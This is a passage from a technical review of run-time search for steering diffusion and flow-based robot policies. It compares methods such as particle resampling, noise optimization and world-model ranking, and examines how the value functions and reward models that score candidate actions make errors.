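where the average runs over all the ways in which the base policy could finish the chunk. If half of them end with reward 0 and half with reward 2, then V is 1.43 for β = 1. This is higher than the mean reward of 1, since a candidate with a chance at the high reward is worth keeping. With the exact V and many proposals, the finished samples follow the reward-tilted distribution. In practice the reward of the estimated final sample often stands in for V. Xiner Li and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 for images,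 molecules and DNA sequences, and none of that says how it performs on a robot. Since the proposals compete only with their siblings, a candidate that has started badly stays in the running, whereas particle resampling would replace it with a copy of a better one.

*Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) optimizes the noise injected during denoising. At each denoising step, the algorithm picks a random noise vector as a pivot and proposes several alternatives. Most are small changes to the pivot, and a fixed fraction are new random draws. The algorithm scores the estimated final image for each alternative, makes the best one the new pivot, and repeats the search several times before taking the denoising step. In image-generation tests, the method improved scores by up to 164 percent over ordinary sampling without using reward gradients.

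With four proposals, five rounds and ten denoising steps, the network has to evaluate 200 proposals, compared with ten evaluations for ordinary generation. The algorithm also treats each step as a separate problem, without accounting for how the noise chosen now affects the choices available later.

Monte Carlo tree search accounts for later choices. Ramesh and Mardani fix a set of noise vectors for every step, so that each sequence of choices is a path through a tree. The search follows paths to the end so that it can score finished images. Four choices at each of 18 steps give about 69 billion paths. The search visits only a sample of them, but the compute it needs still grows with the square of the number of steps, and it cannot try a noise vector outside the original set. Ramesh and Mardani's simpler algorithm matched or beat tree search on images.

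Zhang and colleagues describe breadth-first and depth-first searches. The breadth-first search is particle resampling, with a pruning variant that keeps at most one copy of each particle. The depth-first search follows a single candidate until its estimated score drops below a threshold, then adds noise to return it to an earlier denoising stage and tries again. On image prompts with non-differentiable scorers, depth-first search reached the same quality as best-of-N with up to half the computation, because easy prompts needed few retries. For a robot, though, hard cases need the most retries and are therefore the most likely to delay the next command. Limiting retries bounds the delay, but the robot may then execute a chunk that still scores poorly.

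The same team combined tree search with gradient steps to reach success rates above 90 percent in simulated mazes. On simulated locomotion, they also combined tree search with the gradient of a learned value function, and their average normalized score was 86.1, against 86.6 for the best trained method in the comparison. Only their image tests with non-differentiable scorers measure tree search without gradients.

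The planner that Jeon and colleagues built for their two-peaked reward also relies heavily on gradients. It first generates a set of varied plans, the parents, using a repulsive force that pushes them apart. From each parent it makes children by keeping the plan up to a random point, partly re-noising the rest and denoising it again with gradient guidance. It then picks the highest-scoring plan. In the block-stacking trap, this scored 66.8, against 35.7 for drawing many plans and keeping the best. In an ablation on this task, removing the children lowered the score to 35.5, while removing the repulsive force left it at 66.6, although the paper credits the varied parents with the key advantage. On more ordinary simulated tasks, the planner's lead over drawing many plans was smaller, 36.9 against 31.4 for placing blocks and 61.2 against 59.9 for stacking them.

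One maze task suggests how to combine a gradient with a score that has no useful gradient. The agent has to pass through a hidden spot on the way to its goal. The true score depends only on the path's closest approach to that spot, so nearly every point on the path gets no gradient. The planner instead follows the gradient of a smoother substitute, the distance to the spot summed over the whole path, and uses the true score only to pick the final plan. It averaged 43.7, against 21.1 for sampling many plans and choosing the best. The final choice could use any score, including a binary one, but following the substitute still has to produce plans that score well.

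### Scores that come too early

Methods that resample, prune or backtrack during denoising have to score a chunk before it is finished. They score the estimate Â⁰, which is the average of all the finished chunks that the noisy chunk could become. If half of those chunks pass the obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average runs into it, as the centre of RoboMonkey's fitted Gaussian does. Every finished chunk would score 1, so the soft value is 1, but the estimate scores 0.

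The error is largest near the start, when the noise leaves most options open. *P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026), a planning method for simulated robots, therefore strengthens the weights as denoising proceeds. This gradual strengthening, called tempering, has also been proposed as a protection against over-optimization. Resampling too late doesn't help much, because little randomness remains in the last few steps and copies made there end up almost the same. The useful period for resampling is somewhere between the start and these last steps.

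A binary reward makes this period even shorter. In a precise task, a blurred early estimate will hardly ever count as a success, so all the particles score 0 and have equal weights. Resampling them anyway does harm by discarding particles at random. With four particles, each has a 32 percent chance of being lost at every resampling. Resampling only when the effective sample size is low prevents this, but then no resampling happens until some estimate counts as a success, and until then the method is a more complicated best-of-N.

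Learned scorers may also give meaningless ratings to noisy actions, because they were trained on finished ones. Du and Song were able to train their model on noisy chunks, but Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical for many value functions used with robots, since the data are costly and training a large pretrained model on noisy inputs might damage what it has already learned.

### Keeping alternatives alive

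Resampling is efficient because it discards candidates, but it can discard the wrong ones. After several rounds, all the surviving particles may descend from a single ancestor. If that ancestor was heading left around an obstacle and the left side is blocked, none of the remaining particles goes right. A robot that samples a new population at every decision gets the alternatives back, but it may switch sides between decisions or fail to find again a rare route it had just found.

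P3 keeps its population of plans from one decision to the next and doesn't use the gradient of the constraint violation. It denoises N plans, giving more weight to those whose estimated versions violate the constraints less, and resamples when the effective sample size falls below N/2. The robot executes the first action of the plan with the smallest violation. The controller then shifts every plan forward by one action, adds moderate noise, and denoises the plans again using the new observation.

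Simsir and colleagues tested the steps separately, which makes their paper the best available comparison of resampling with best-of-N in control. Their constraints, such as forbidden regions, appeared only at test time. The figures are the share of simulated trials that reached the goal without violating any:

| Simulated task | Best-of-N, new plans each time | Resampling, new plans each time | Best-of-N, kept plans | P3 |
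|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in a cluttered corridor | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Large maze, narrow passage | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Medium maze, direct route blocked | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

When the controller made new plans each time, resampling helped in the corridor but made no real difference in the mazes. The corridor result is uncertain because success had a standard deviation of about 0.4 across the five trained models. Keeping the plans mattered more than resampling. In the narrow maze, the large gain appeared only when the controller both kept the plans and resampled them. In the blocked maze, all four methods did badly because the base model rarely proposes the detour.

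The team also worked out why keeping plans helps in an idealized case. If the model takes a certain route 1 percent of the time, a controller needs 69 independent samples for an even chance of finding it. Once found, the route can survive re-noising with probability at least one half if it differs enough from the alternatives to remain recognizable, but too much noise erases it. In the corridor, success was 0.97 or more at moderate noise levels and fell to 0.40 at the highest level tested.

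Keeping plans also saves time, because each decision runs only the last part of the denoising process. On an RTX 4070 Ti, P3 took 65 milliseconds per decision in the corridor, compared with 112 for resampling from scratch. But kept plans can go stale. P3 can replace some of its lowest-weighted plans with new ones, and without this step its success rate in another corridor was 0.88, compared with 0.97 for the version that started over each time.

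These were obstacle-avoidance and navigation tasks in which every constraint was a region or boundary in the plane. The arm had to reach a line without touching anything. Other methods also did better than P3 on some tasks. One that corrects a single plan by optimization succeeded in every trial in a maze with wide obstacles, and simple projection reached 0.91 in the narrow maze.

### When copies stay identical

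Flow policies usually draw noise only at the start, so identical particles stay identical. Suppose resampling turns particles A, B, C and D into one C and three D's. The robot then denoises D three times and ends with two different chunks, where best-of-N would have four. If both methods start from the same noise and choose by the same final score, resampling can't find a higher-scoring chunk than best-of-N, because its finished chunks are a subset of the ones best-of-N compares.

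The pruning variant that Zhang and colleagues propose for deterministic samplers stops denoising the weak particles, and the saved computation can be used for more starting points. This is essentially best-of-N with earlier elimination.

Another way is to put randomness back. Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026), in *BayesFP*, replace the flow policy's deterministic rule with a random process that has the same distribution of chunks at every time t. In the notation used here, where t runs from noise at 0 to the finished action at 1, the chunk x moves by

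dx = (v + (σ²/2) · ∇ ln q) dt + σ dW,

where dW is fresh random noise and σ its strength. The term ∇ ln q points toward more probable chunks and exactly compensates for the noise. It requires no new network, because for Gaussian starting noise it equals (t·v − x)/(1 − t). Two copies of a particle now receive different noise and separate. The equivalence is exact only for infinitely small steps, so a policy that takes ten large ones may lose some accuracy.

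BayesFP also pushes each particle along the gradient of a cost and uses the weights to correct for the difference between the resulting distribution and the intended tilted one. The push requires a cost that is differentiable almost everywhere. Removing the push but keeping the added noise would give ordinary particle resampling for flow policies, which works with any score, differentiable or not.

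Comparing BayesFP with plain gradient guidance shows roughly what the weights add. In one simulated task, Sirigiri and colleagues placed a cylinder at the point where two arms pass an object to each other. The base policy succeeded 12 percent of the time, plain guidance 38 percent and BayesFP 56 percent. Guidance alone often pushed the arms to opposite sides of the cylinder, where they could no longer meet. With a V-shaped obstacle, success was about equal, at 72 percent for guidance and 75 percent for BayesFP, but collisions fell from 43 percent with guidance to 14 percent with BayesFP.

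They also ran BayesFP with π0.5 on four simulated tasks that the policy had not trained on. Success rose from 14 to 28 percent, 8 to 16, 13 to 36, and 0 to 10. In the last task, taking mugs off a shelf, BayesFP also raised the share of time steps in collision from 1.1 to 9.9 percent, perhaps because the base policy rarely came close to finishing. On a small real arm, an SO101, a mug placed in the way caused collisions in 98 percent of attempts with the base policy and 6 percent with BayesFP, and every attempt still succeeded. When the robot had to put an object into the right-hand of two mugs, a cost function that ruled out the left one raised correct choices from 72 to 100 percent.

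Four particles were enough for a simple obstacle in simulation, and the team recommends at least eight for harder shapes and for real robots. With π0.5, the control rate fell from about 30 to 15 updates a second, mostly because the system rebuilds its map of obstacles each time it plans.

With single-pass policies, only the starting noise can be varied, and Chen and colleagues optimize it directly. Their method, INSPO, starts with a population of noise vectors, runs the policy on each, predicts the robot's resulting motion, and measures any constraint violations. It then updates each vector by gradient descent and repeats. Half of the population carries over to the next decision, and the rest is replaced with new noise.

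An unrestricted optimizer could choose noise vectors unlike those used in training, and the policy's outputs might then be useless. INSPO limits this with the penalty (‖x‖²/n − 1)², where n is the number of entries in the noise vector x. The penalty is zero when the vector's length is √n, and nearly all random Gaussian vectors with many entries have a length close to that, about 15.5 for a chunk of 240 numbers. The penalty depends only on length, so a vector with a typical length can still be unusual in other ways.

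Chen and colleagues report that INSPO achieved better task success and constraint satisfaction than best-of-N in simulated tests that included the Push-T task and the π0.5 policy. But INSPO requires a gradient through the constraints, the motion model and the policy. If the reward has no gradient, small random changes to the noise, which Ramesh and Mardani use for image generation, could replace gradient descent, but this would require many more policy evaluations. Another option is to use reinforcement learning to learn in advance which noise to use.

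### A real robot without gradients

*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied particle resampling to a real robot arm that hands parts and tools to a person. The base policy, π0.5 fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations, sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready. Some action chunks in the demonstrations begin while the person is still working and end with the arm already moving, so the policy learned to start moving in scenes where it should have waited.

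A short hand-written reward formula corrects this. Xu and colleagues found the arm's usual waiting positions by clustering the demonstrations. A chunk gets a high reward if it ends near the closest waiting position and doesn't drift away from it. Outside a certain radius, the reward is zero for every chunk, which turns the steering off and lets the robot complete a handover. The system denoises 16 particles, resamples them by reward, and selects the best. This takes 88.8 milliseconds, compared with 67.2 for a single ordinary chunk. A second mechanism then pulls the selected chunk toward the waiting position.

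In a test with a person sitting still for five minutes, the unsteered robot started a handover too early seven times on average and drifted by 0.99 metres. The steered robot made no false starts and drifted by 0.06 metres. There were only two runs of each kind. The steered runs also used the pull, so the result doesn't show how much the resampling contributed. When the person did want the tool, the steered robot took 0.40 seconds to react, compared with 0.29 seconds for the unsteered robot.

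A study with 16 participants compared the steered robot, which executed 12 actions per chunk, with an unsteered one that executed four. The steered robot finished faster and had fewer failures that required a reset, but it made more small mistakes and bumped into people's hands more often (0.5 times per participant, against 0.06). Because the chunk lengths also differed, the study doesn't isolate the effect of steering.

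Few of the methods tested on robots or simulated agents actually work without a gradient:

| Method | Needs a gradient of the score? | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuide (Du and Song) | Yes | Simulated and real arms |
| Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner (Jeon and colleagues) | For refining plans, not for the final choice | Simulated mazes and arm |
| BayesFP (Sirigiri and colleagues) | Yes, almost everywhere | Simulated and real arms |
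| INSPO (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, also through the policy | Simulated manipulation |
| P3 (Simsir and colleagues) | No | Simulated obstacle avoidance and mazes |
| Waiting-position steering (Xu and colleagues) | No | Real arm |

Even the scores in the last two rows could have supplied a gradient. P3's score measures how far a plan enters a forbidden region, and the waiting reward changes smoothly with the arm's position inside the radius. Neither system used the gradient, but both received graded scores, which differ between a near miss and a bad failure. A success-or-failure reward for manipulation scores both the same. The experiments with truly non-differentiable scorers come from image generation.

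### Objectives in order of priority

Robots often have several objectives, and some matter more than others. The usual approach is to add them up with weights, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Suppose plan A scores 1.0 on the task but enters a forbidden region by one centimetre, while plan B scores 0.3 and stays out. With a penalty of 0.1 per centimetre, A totals 0.9 and B totals 0.3, so A is ranked higher. B ranks higher only if the penalty exceeds 0.7 per centimetre, or 1.4 per centimetre if A enters the region by half a centimetre.

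A ranked rule compares the plans on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. Plan B then ranks higher whatever the task scores are. Such a rule has no useful gradient, since an arbitrarily small intrusion can reverse the order, but a method that selects among candidates can apply it by sorting. INSPO makes its final choice this way. It first excludes every candidate whose next actions break a constraint, then picks the remaining one whose noise has changed least from the original sample. This keeps the robot close to what the policy would have done without steering.

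Ranking is harder to use during denoising, because resampling needs weights and a ranking gives only an order. An engineer can assign weights by position, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, but then a tiny difference between two particles counts as much as a large one. Early estimates are also the least reliable, so a strict rule would eliminate a particle because its blurred average touches an obstacle that the finished chunk would avoid.

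Jeon and colleagues used a weighted sum to express priorities in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot had to visit four goals in a prescribed order. Each goal's weight in the score reflected its priority. Their planner reached 66 percent of the goals, compared with 61 percent for sampling many plans and keeping the best. But on average the robot visited only 34 percent of the six possible pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 30 percent for this sampling method. Missed goals account for part of the low figure, but a weighted sum also lets a nearby low-priority goal outscore a distant one that should have come first.

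## Where the score comes from: value functions, visual reward models and predicted outcomes

The searches described so far take the score as given, but a scorer's typical mistakes depend on its input and training data. A value function receives the current image, an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" and a candidate action, and estimates the return that would follow. A visual reward model receives the instruction and images of an execution and rates what the images show, so on its own it can only rate movements the robot has already made. To choose among candidates with it, the system also needs a world model or a simulator to predict the images or object positions that each candidate would lead to.

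| Component | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Observation, instruction, candidate action | Estimated return | Recorded episodes with rewards |
| Visual reward model | Instruction, images of an execution | Progress or success score | Videos with progress or success labels |
| World model | Observation, candidate action | Future images or object positions | Recorded observations and actions, without rewards |

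*World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction. By its definition, a value function or reward model only summarizes how useful a situation is, while a world model has to predict how the situation changes when the robot acts. When something goes wrong, an engineer can watch the video predicted by an image-based world model but has only a single number to inspect from a value function.

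### A value function from unlabelled demonstrations

The value function in V-GPS, which nearly doubled a real arm's success rate, is a network with 25.6 million parameters. It processes the image and instruction together, takes in the seven numbers of the action near the end of the network, and outputs one value. Nakamoto and colleagues trained it on about 175,000 demonstrations from two kinds of robot. The demonstrations came with instructions but no rewards, so the team assigned a reward of 0 to each of the last three steps and −1 to every earlier step. In demonstrations recorded at 5 Hz, the last three steps cover 0.6 seconds.

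A discount factor of 0.98 makes later rewards count for less. For a moment k steps before the final three, the return along the recorded demonstration is

−(1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98ᵏ⁻¹) = −50 · (1 − 0.98ᵏ),

which is −9.1 for k = 10 and −16.6 for k = 20. The value is therefore a discounted count of the steps left before the end. An action scores well if it seems to lead quickly to a situation like the last moments of a recording with that instruction.

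The training algorithm, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), estimates an action's value as its reward plus 0.98 times the estimated value of what follows. A second term in the training loss lowers the estimates for actions that a learned policy proposes and raises them for recorded actions. This term stops lowering an estimate once it falls below the value of a reference policy. Lowering the estimates matters for search because any estimator overrates some unfamiliar actions, and best-of-N would favour them.

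Nakamoto and colleagues also trained a value function with implicit Q-learning (IQL), and in simulation it too raised the average success of all five policies. On the eggplant task, Cal-QL did better with Octo-small (84 percent against 59), but IQL did better with OpenVLA (54 percent against 20). So a value function that works well for one policy's samples can do less well for another's. The amount of data mattered less, since an IQL function trained on a tenth of one dataset still raised Octo-small's success on the eggplant task from 49 to 55 percent.

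Each algorithm also trains its own simple policy alongside the value function. Neither policy ever completed the two simulated tasks the team tried, because both kept the gripper open.

The position-based label counts the end of every recording as a success, whether or not the mushroom stayed on the cloth, although Nakamoto and colleagues describe such data as mixed in quality. If two demonstrations both reach the end, the penalty of −1 per step favours a hasty grasp over a careful one. The recipe also pairs each recording only with its own instruction, so the network is never trained on an example in which the robot neatly puts the wrong vegetable in the pot and receives a low reward. It may still learn some of this distinction from the instructions, but the labels don't require it.

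### Ranking predicted outcomes

With a world model, the scorer can rate an action's predicted outcome instead of the action itself. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents two kinds of run-time search based on this idea, together called Generative Predictive Control (GPC). I denotes the recent observations, W the world model and R the reward.

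GPC-RANK is best-of-N with a prediction step. It scores each sampled chunk a by R(W(I, a)), the reward R of the predicted future W(I, a). Since R only has to rank the predictions, it can be non-differentiable. In one version, GPT-4o is given the task and the last predicted frame for each of ten candidates, and selects the best image.

GPC-OPT starts from one sampled chunk and repeats the update

a ← a + η · ∇ₐ R(W(I, a)),

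where η is the step size. The gradient can run from the reward through the predicted images back to the motor commands because the world model is a neural network. The reward has to be differentiable too, so GPT-4o's choice of an image can't drive GPC-OPT. The update has no KL penalty either. Only the starting point and the limited number of steps keep the result near what the policy would have done.

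For image-based tasks, the world model is itself a diffusion model. It predicts the next image from four recent images and an action, then takes its own prediction as input for the next step. Small errors can build up this way, so Qi and colleagues trained the model first on single images and then on whole sequences. They also set the model's starting noise to zero, so the same action always gives the same prediction. Without this change, GPC-OPT failed because the randomness made its gradients unstable.

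Demonstrations alone make poor training data for a world model because they mostly show the results of competent actions, and a search also needs predictions of what happens when the gripper misses the block. Qi and colleagues added recordings of people or simple controllers moving things at random, which improved both kinds of search by about 10 percent on simulated Push-T.

The main GPC test measures how much the pushed block overlaps its target, with 1 for a perfect match. In a simulated version where the policy and the world model receive exact positions instead of images, the base policy scored 0.812. GPC-RANK reached 0.898 with 100 candidates, 0.932 with 1,000 and 0.934 with 5,000. Planning with the true simulator in place of the learned model scored 0.952, so a better world model could have added only about 0.02. GPC-OPT scored 0.886 from a single starting chunk.

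Images make the problem harder and much slower:

| Simulated Push-T from images | Candidates | Gradient steps | Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.5 |
| GPC-RANK | 50 | 0 | 0.698 | 5.8 |
| GPC-RANK | 100 | 0 | 0.739 | 11.7 |
| GPC-OPT | 1 | 25 | 0.791 | 39.1 |
| Both combined | 10 | 25 | 0.882 | 374.1 |

The best result took more than six minutes of computation per decision, which covers nine robot actions. GPC-OPT also beat ranking here, which it had not done with exact positions. An engineer with a non-differentiable reward could not get that extra gain unless a smooth network could replace the reward.

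The policy's samples were still essential. When Qi and colleagues searched through the same kind of world model without the policy, using random sampling or gradients, success on image-based Push-T stayed below 0.2. In four simulated tasks, the best version of GPC-RANK scored higher overall than V-GPS and two world-model methods, all trained on the same data.

In ten-trial tests on a real arm, GPC did better than the base policy at Push-T and at folding clothes. GPC-RANK took about three seconds per decision. Folding is hard to score with a hand-written measurement because no simple number describes the state of a shirt. The team instead gave demonstrations a higher reward after each successful grasp and move, and trained a network to predict that reward from images. Like the labels in V-GPS, these rewards describe progress through a competent demonstration and don't cover the many ways of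 crumpling a shirt.

When a world model predicts the outcome, a candidate's score can be wrong because the reward function scores the predicted frames incorrectly or because the frames themselves are wrong. Qi and colleagues checked how closely predicted frames resembled real ones. But Wang and colleagues warn that a model can generate plausible video while getting contact wrong or letting an object vanish. The few pixels that show whether the gripper is holding a handle hardly affect a frame's average similarity to the real one. A search can also favour plans whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically, and more search makes this worse.

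### Correcting the plan before searching around it

Sampling from a policy finds nothing if the policy has no idea what to do in the new scene. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, use a vision-language model to propose a plan and then search near it:

1. The vision-language model proposes a goal such as moving the gripper to a certain point. It marks the point in several camera views, from which the system computes a position in space.
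2. A conventional controller turns the goal into robot commands, and the world model predicts a video of the result.
3. The vision-language model looks for large errors in that video and corrects the goal. If the gripper would hit the rim of a basket, for example, it raises the target.
4. The system lays a grid of N nearby goals around the corrected one and predicts the outcome of each.
5. The vision-language model ranks the predicted outcomes, and the robot carries out the best one.

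In step 4, the system predicts where each nearby goal would put the gripper. For delicate actions such as grasping, it also predicts what a trained grasping policy would do from there, because a picture of a mug in the gripper is easier to rate than the starting position alone.

The method needs no gradient of the reward because the vision-language model only gives corrections and rankings. Most of the method's candidates don't come from a base policy, so the world model may have to predict motions that are not in its training data. To help, the system draws the robot's future pose as a skeleton in each frame, so the world model only has to predict how everything else responds.

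A bound on the value lost in one decision, under some smoothness assumptions, helps explain the design. Up to constants, the loss is at most

h · N^(−1/d) + (the part of the proposal's error beyond the reach of both searches) + (errors in correction, prediction and ranking),

where h is the radius of the local search and d is the number of dimensions. With three dimensions, a grid twice as fine needs eight times as many candidates. In the 240-dimensional space of raw commands described earlier, it would need 2²⁴⁰ times as many, which is why the planner searches over goals. N appears only in the first term. Once the errors of the vision-language model and the world model dominate, the bound promises nothing from more candidates.

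The paper also compares planning with imitation in an idealized setting. A planner that learns how the world responds can reuse that knowledge for every task, while an imitator needs demonstrations of each one. This advantage requires a known reward for every new task. If the planner has to learn each reward separately, each new task takes it about as much learning as it takes the imitator. In the real system, the vision-language model's judgment replaces the known reward.

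Zhang, Huang and Du report that the planner outperformed generalist policies and other planners built on vision-language models, in simulation and on a real robot. The tests included long tasks and objects in new positions. They credit the correction step with avoiding collisions on the real robot.

### Reward models for many robots and tasks

GPC's learned rewards were trained for one task at a time. Two models from 2026 are designed to rate any manipulation video against any instruction. They could also score predicted videos, though they were trained and tested mainly on recordings of actual executions.

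*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that grades a whole episode from its video and the instruction, on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task fully completed). An episode in which the robot handles the wrong object gets a 1. The team chose grades because, in simulated reinforcement learning, policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure score.

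Most public robot recordings show successes, so the team had to create examples of failure from existing videos. Language models wrote new instructions for the videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to place the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The team also cut successful videos short. GPT-5 mini then checked the grades and rejected inconsistent ones. The training set also includes real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials scored by people. The team trained two versions of the model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a total of 45,072 graded examples.

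The test set contains 2,831 examples, each checked by a person, and their task descriptions don't appear in the training set. The 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.665 grades on average and the smaller one by 0.845. GPT-5 mini came close to the larger model at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, was off by 0.906. The general-purpose models tested here date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy varied widely between the datasets in the test. The larger RoboReward model's average error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

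An average error of two-thirds of a grade could come from a model that is one grade off in two cases out of three, which would still rank most candidates sensibly. It could also come from a model that is exactly right five times out of six but gives a complete failure the top score of 5 the sixth time.

*Robometer* takes a different approach to failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, collected over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts that nobody had graded. It's hard to say whether a failed attempt got 30 or 50 percent of the way, but easy to say that a successful one was better. The model, built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, therefore learns from three signals at once:

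- Progress: in an expert demonstration of T frames, frame t has the target t/T.
- Success: the final frame of a demonstration counts as success and earlier frames don't, with corrections for recordings that ran on after the task was done.
- Preference: of two videos, the model predicts which one better fulfils the instruction.

The third signal uses several kinds of pairs. Some pair an expert demonstration with a failure at the same task. Others pair it with a video of a different task, whose progress target is then set to 0 throughout. Others play part of a demonstration backwards, so the robot seems to undo its work. In use, Robometer needs only one video and returns a progress estimate and a success probability for each frame.

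Liang and colleagues report that Robometer's scores matched the correct ranking of executions 14 percent better than those of earlier reward models, and that it was 32 percent better, in relative terms, at telling successful executions from poorer ones. The evaluation included recordings from six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. These figures are averages relative to other models, so they don't show how often Robometer is wrong. Its progress target also shares a weakness with the V-GPS label, which is that it measures time and so keeps rising even if the demonstrator pauses halfway.

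### Wrong grades for fixed videos

Even without any search, scorers make mistakes that a person would spot immediately. Lee and colleagues give three examples from real-robot videos, all errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, not RoboReward. In the first, the gripper slipped to the side of a drawer that stayed closed, and the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot pulled the drawer open, and the model gave it a 2. In the third, the task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave the robot a 5 while it was still holding the toy above the towel.

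Lee and colleagues then had the same model describe the videos. It correctly identified the drawer, the handle and the objects around them, but it described the failed attempt as fingers closing round the handle and pulling. Its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper about to grasp. The team suggests that, for the failed attempt, the model filled in a typical course of events from partial evidence. A scorer that did this would score failures too highly when they nearly looked like successes.

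Wording is another source of error. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, kept the video fixed and changed only the instruction. In one example, a video got a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Their benchmark has 2,390 real-robot recordings with about nine paraphrases each. Three language models filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. In a sample of 210, they caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had flagged.

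The main measure is the share of recordings that got at least one failing grade (1 or 2) and at least one passing grade (4 or 5) for instructions with the same meaning:

| Model | Synonyms (%) | New sentence structure (%) | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
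| RoboReward 8B | 3.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

One contradiction among nine paraphrases is enough to count, so these figures are higher than the risk for a single request. Individual paraphrases in the last column reversed RoboReward 8B's verdict on the original instruction 4.2 percent of the time. Larger general-purpose models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones. RoboReward's training on graded robot videos, many with altered instructions, seems to have helped more than model size.

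Wording affects best-of-N less directly. All the candidates for one decision share the same instruction, so a paraphrase that lowers every score by one grade doesn't change which candidate is chosen. It does harm only if it changes their order. Jeung and colleagues tested this by using models to choose among recorded executions. Of two models with similar average error, the one with fewer contradictions chose executions that had made more real progress, so average error alone didn't show which model was better at selection.

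### Accuracy on the executions that a search selects

A fixed test set measures how well a scorer does on executions collected beforehand, but a search depends on how well it does on the candidates it scores highest. Suppose 1 percent of a policy's candidates are failures that the scorer rates above every success, and that it ranks all the others correctly. This scorer is nearly perfect on ordinary samples, but best-of-N will execute one of these failures whenever at least one appears among the N candidates. If the candidates are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 10 percent for N = 10 and 39 percent for N = 50.

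Lee and colleagues offer evidence that test accuracy is nevertheless a good guide. They trained policies on three simulated tasks using reward models of varying accuracy, and the models' accuracy on held-out executions correlated strongly with the policies' success (r = 0.83). The more accurate model also did better in training on a real arm. RoboReward 8B raised success from 5 to 50 percent on one task and from 10 to 80 percent on another, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reached only 10 and 45 percent. However, the reward models compared in simulation were the untrained base model and versions from successive stages of training, which probably differ more in overall quality than in the kind of mistake they make. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about a model that is accurate on average but wrong about one particular kind of failure.

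For example, testing only on RoboArena would have missed the harm from training the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward without the manufactured failures. Leaving them out kept the model's error on RoboArena about the same (0.797 grades, against 0.806 with them), but raised its error on the full test set from 0.845 to 1.450.

Luo and colleagues found a similar blind spot in Robometer on their simulated drawer task. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54 percent, barely better than chance. Only about a sixth of the failures were of this kind, so they hardly lowered the overall figure. But they were the failures with high scores, so a search for high scores will find them before other failures.

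## Search at run time compared with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot makes many attempts before deployment, and an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust a network's weights. After this training, a single sample should be about as good as the one a search would have picked.

### When the two have the same target

Search and training aim at the same behaviour if they use the same reward, over the same scope, with the same KL penalty. For a single chunk, the shared target is the reward-tilted distribution derived earlier. For a whole episode, the objective adds up the rewards and penalties of all the decisions:

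E[r₁ + … + r_T] − β · E[sum over decisions of KL(q(·|O) ‖ p₀(·|O))].

If the observation O contains everything relevant about the scene, working backwards from the last decision gives the best policy:

q(a|O) = p₀(a|O) · exp(Q(O, a)/β) / Z(O).

Here Q(O, a) is the expected reward from executing a and then acting optimally, minus β times the later KL penalties. A search that scored unlimited samples with this Q would behave exactly like a perfectly trained policy.

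A different scorer can change even the first move. Suppose a robot has to get a block into a bin. It can drop the block down a chute, which works 30 percent of the time whatever the robot does next, or it can pick the block up and then place it, which the base policy does correctly only 10 percent of the time. A scorer that predicts the base policy's return gives the chute 0.30 and the grasp 0.10, so the search chooses the chute. But the robot will also be steering when it places the block. With β = 0.25, steering raises that 10 percent to 86 percent, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 1.58 nats, as in the earlier two-action table. The correct Q for the grasp is therefore 0.86 − 0.25 × 1.58 ≈ 0.46, which is higher than the chute's 0.30.

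### Where practice departs from the target

Real searches draw few samples. In the same example, the target places the block correctly 86 percent of the time, but a set of ten candidates includes a correct placement only 65 percent of the time. Reaching 86 percent takes about 19 candidates.

Most scorers also estimate something other than Q, the expected return. VERITAS measures the distance to a drawn line, and RoboMonkey's scorer measures similarity to a human's action.

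Training departs from the target in other ways. Many RL methods limit how far each update moves the policy from its previous version but don't penalize its total distance from the base policy. After many updates, the policy may do things that the base policy almost never did. This helps when the reward is right and the demonstrations were poor. But training also needs some attempts to earn reward. If every attempt fails and scores 0, the scores don't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

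### Learning from a reward that has no gradient

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of RL algorithms, change the weights in the direction

E[sum over decisions of ∇ ln π(a|O) · (return after a)].

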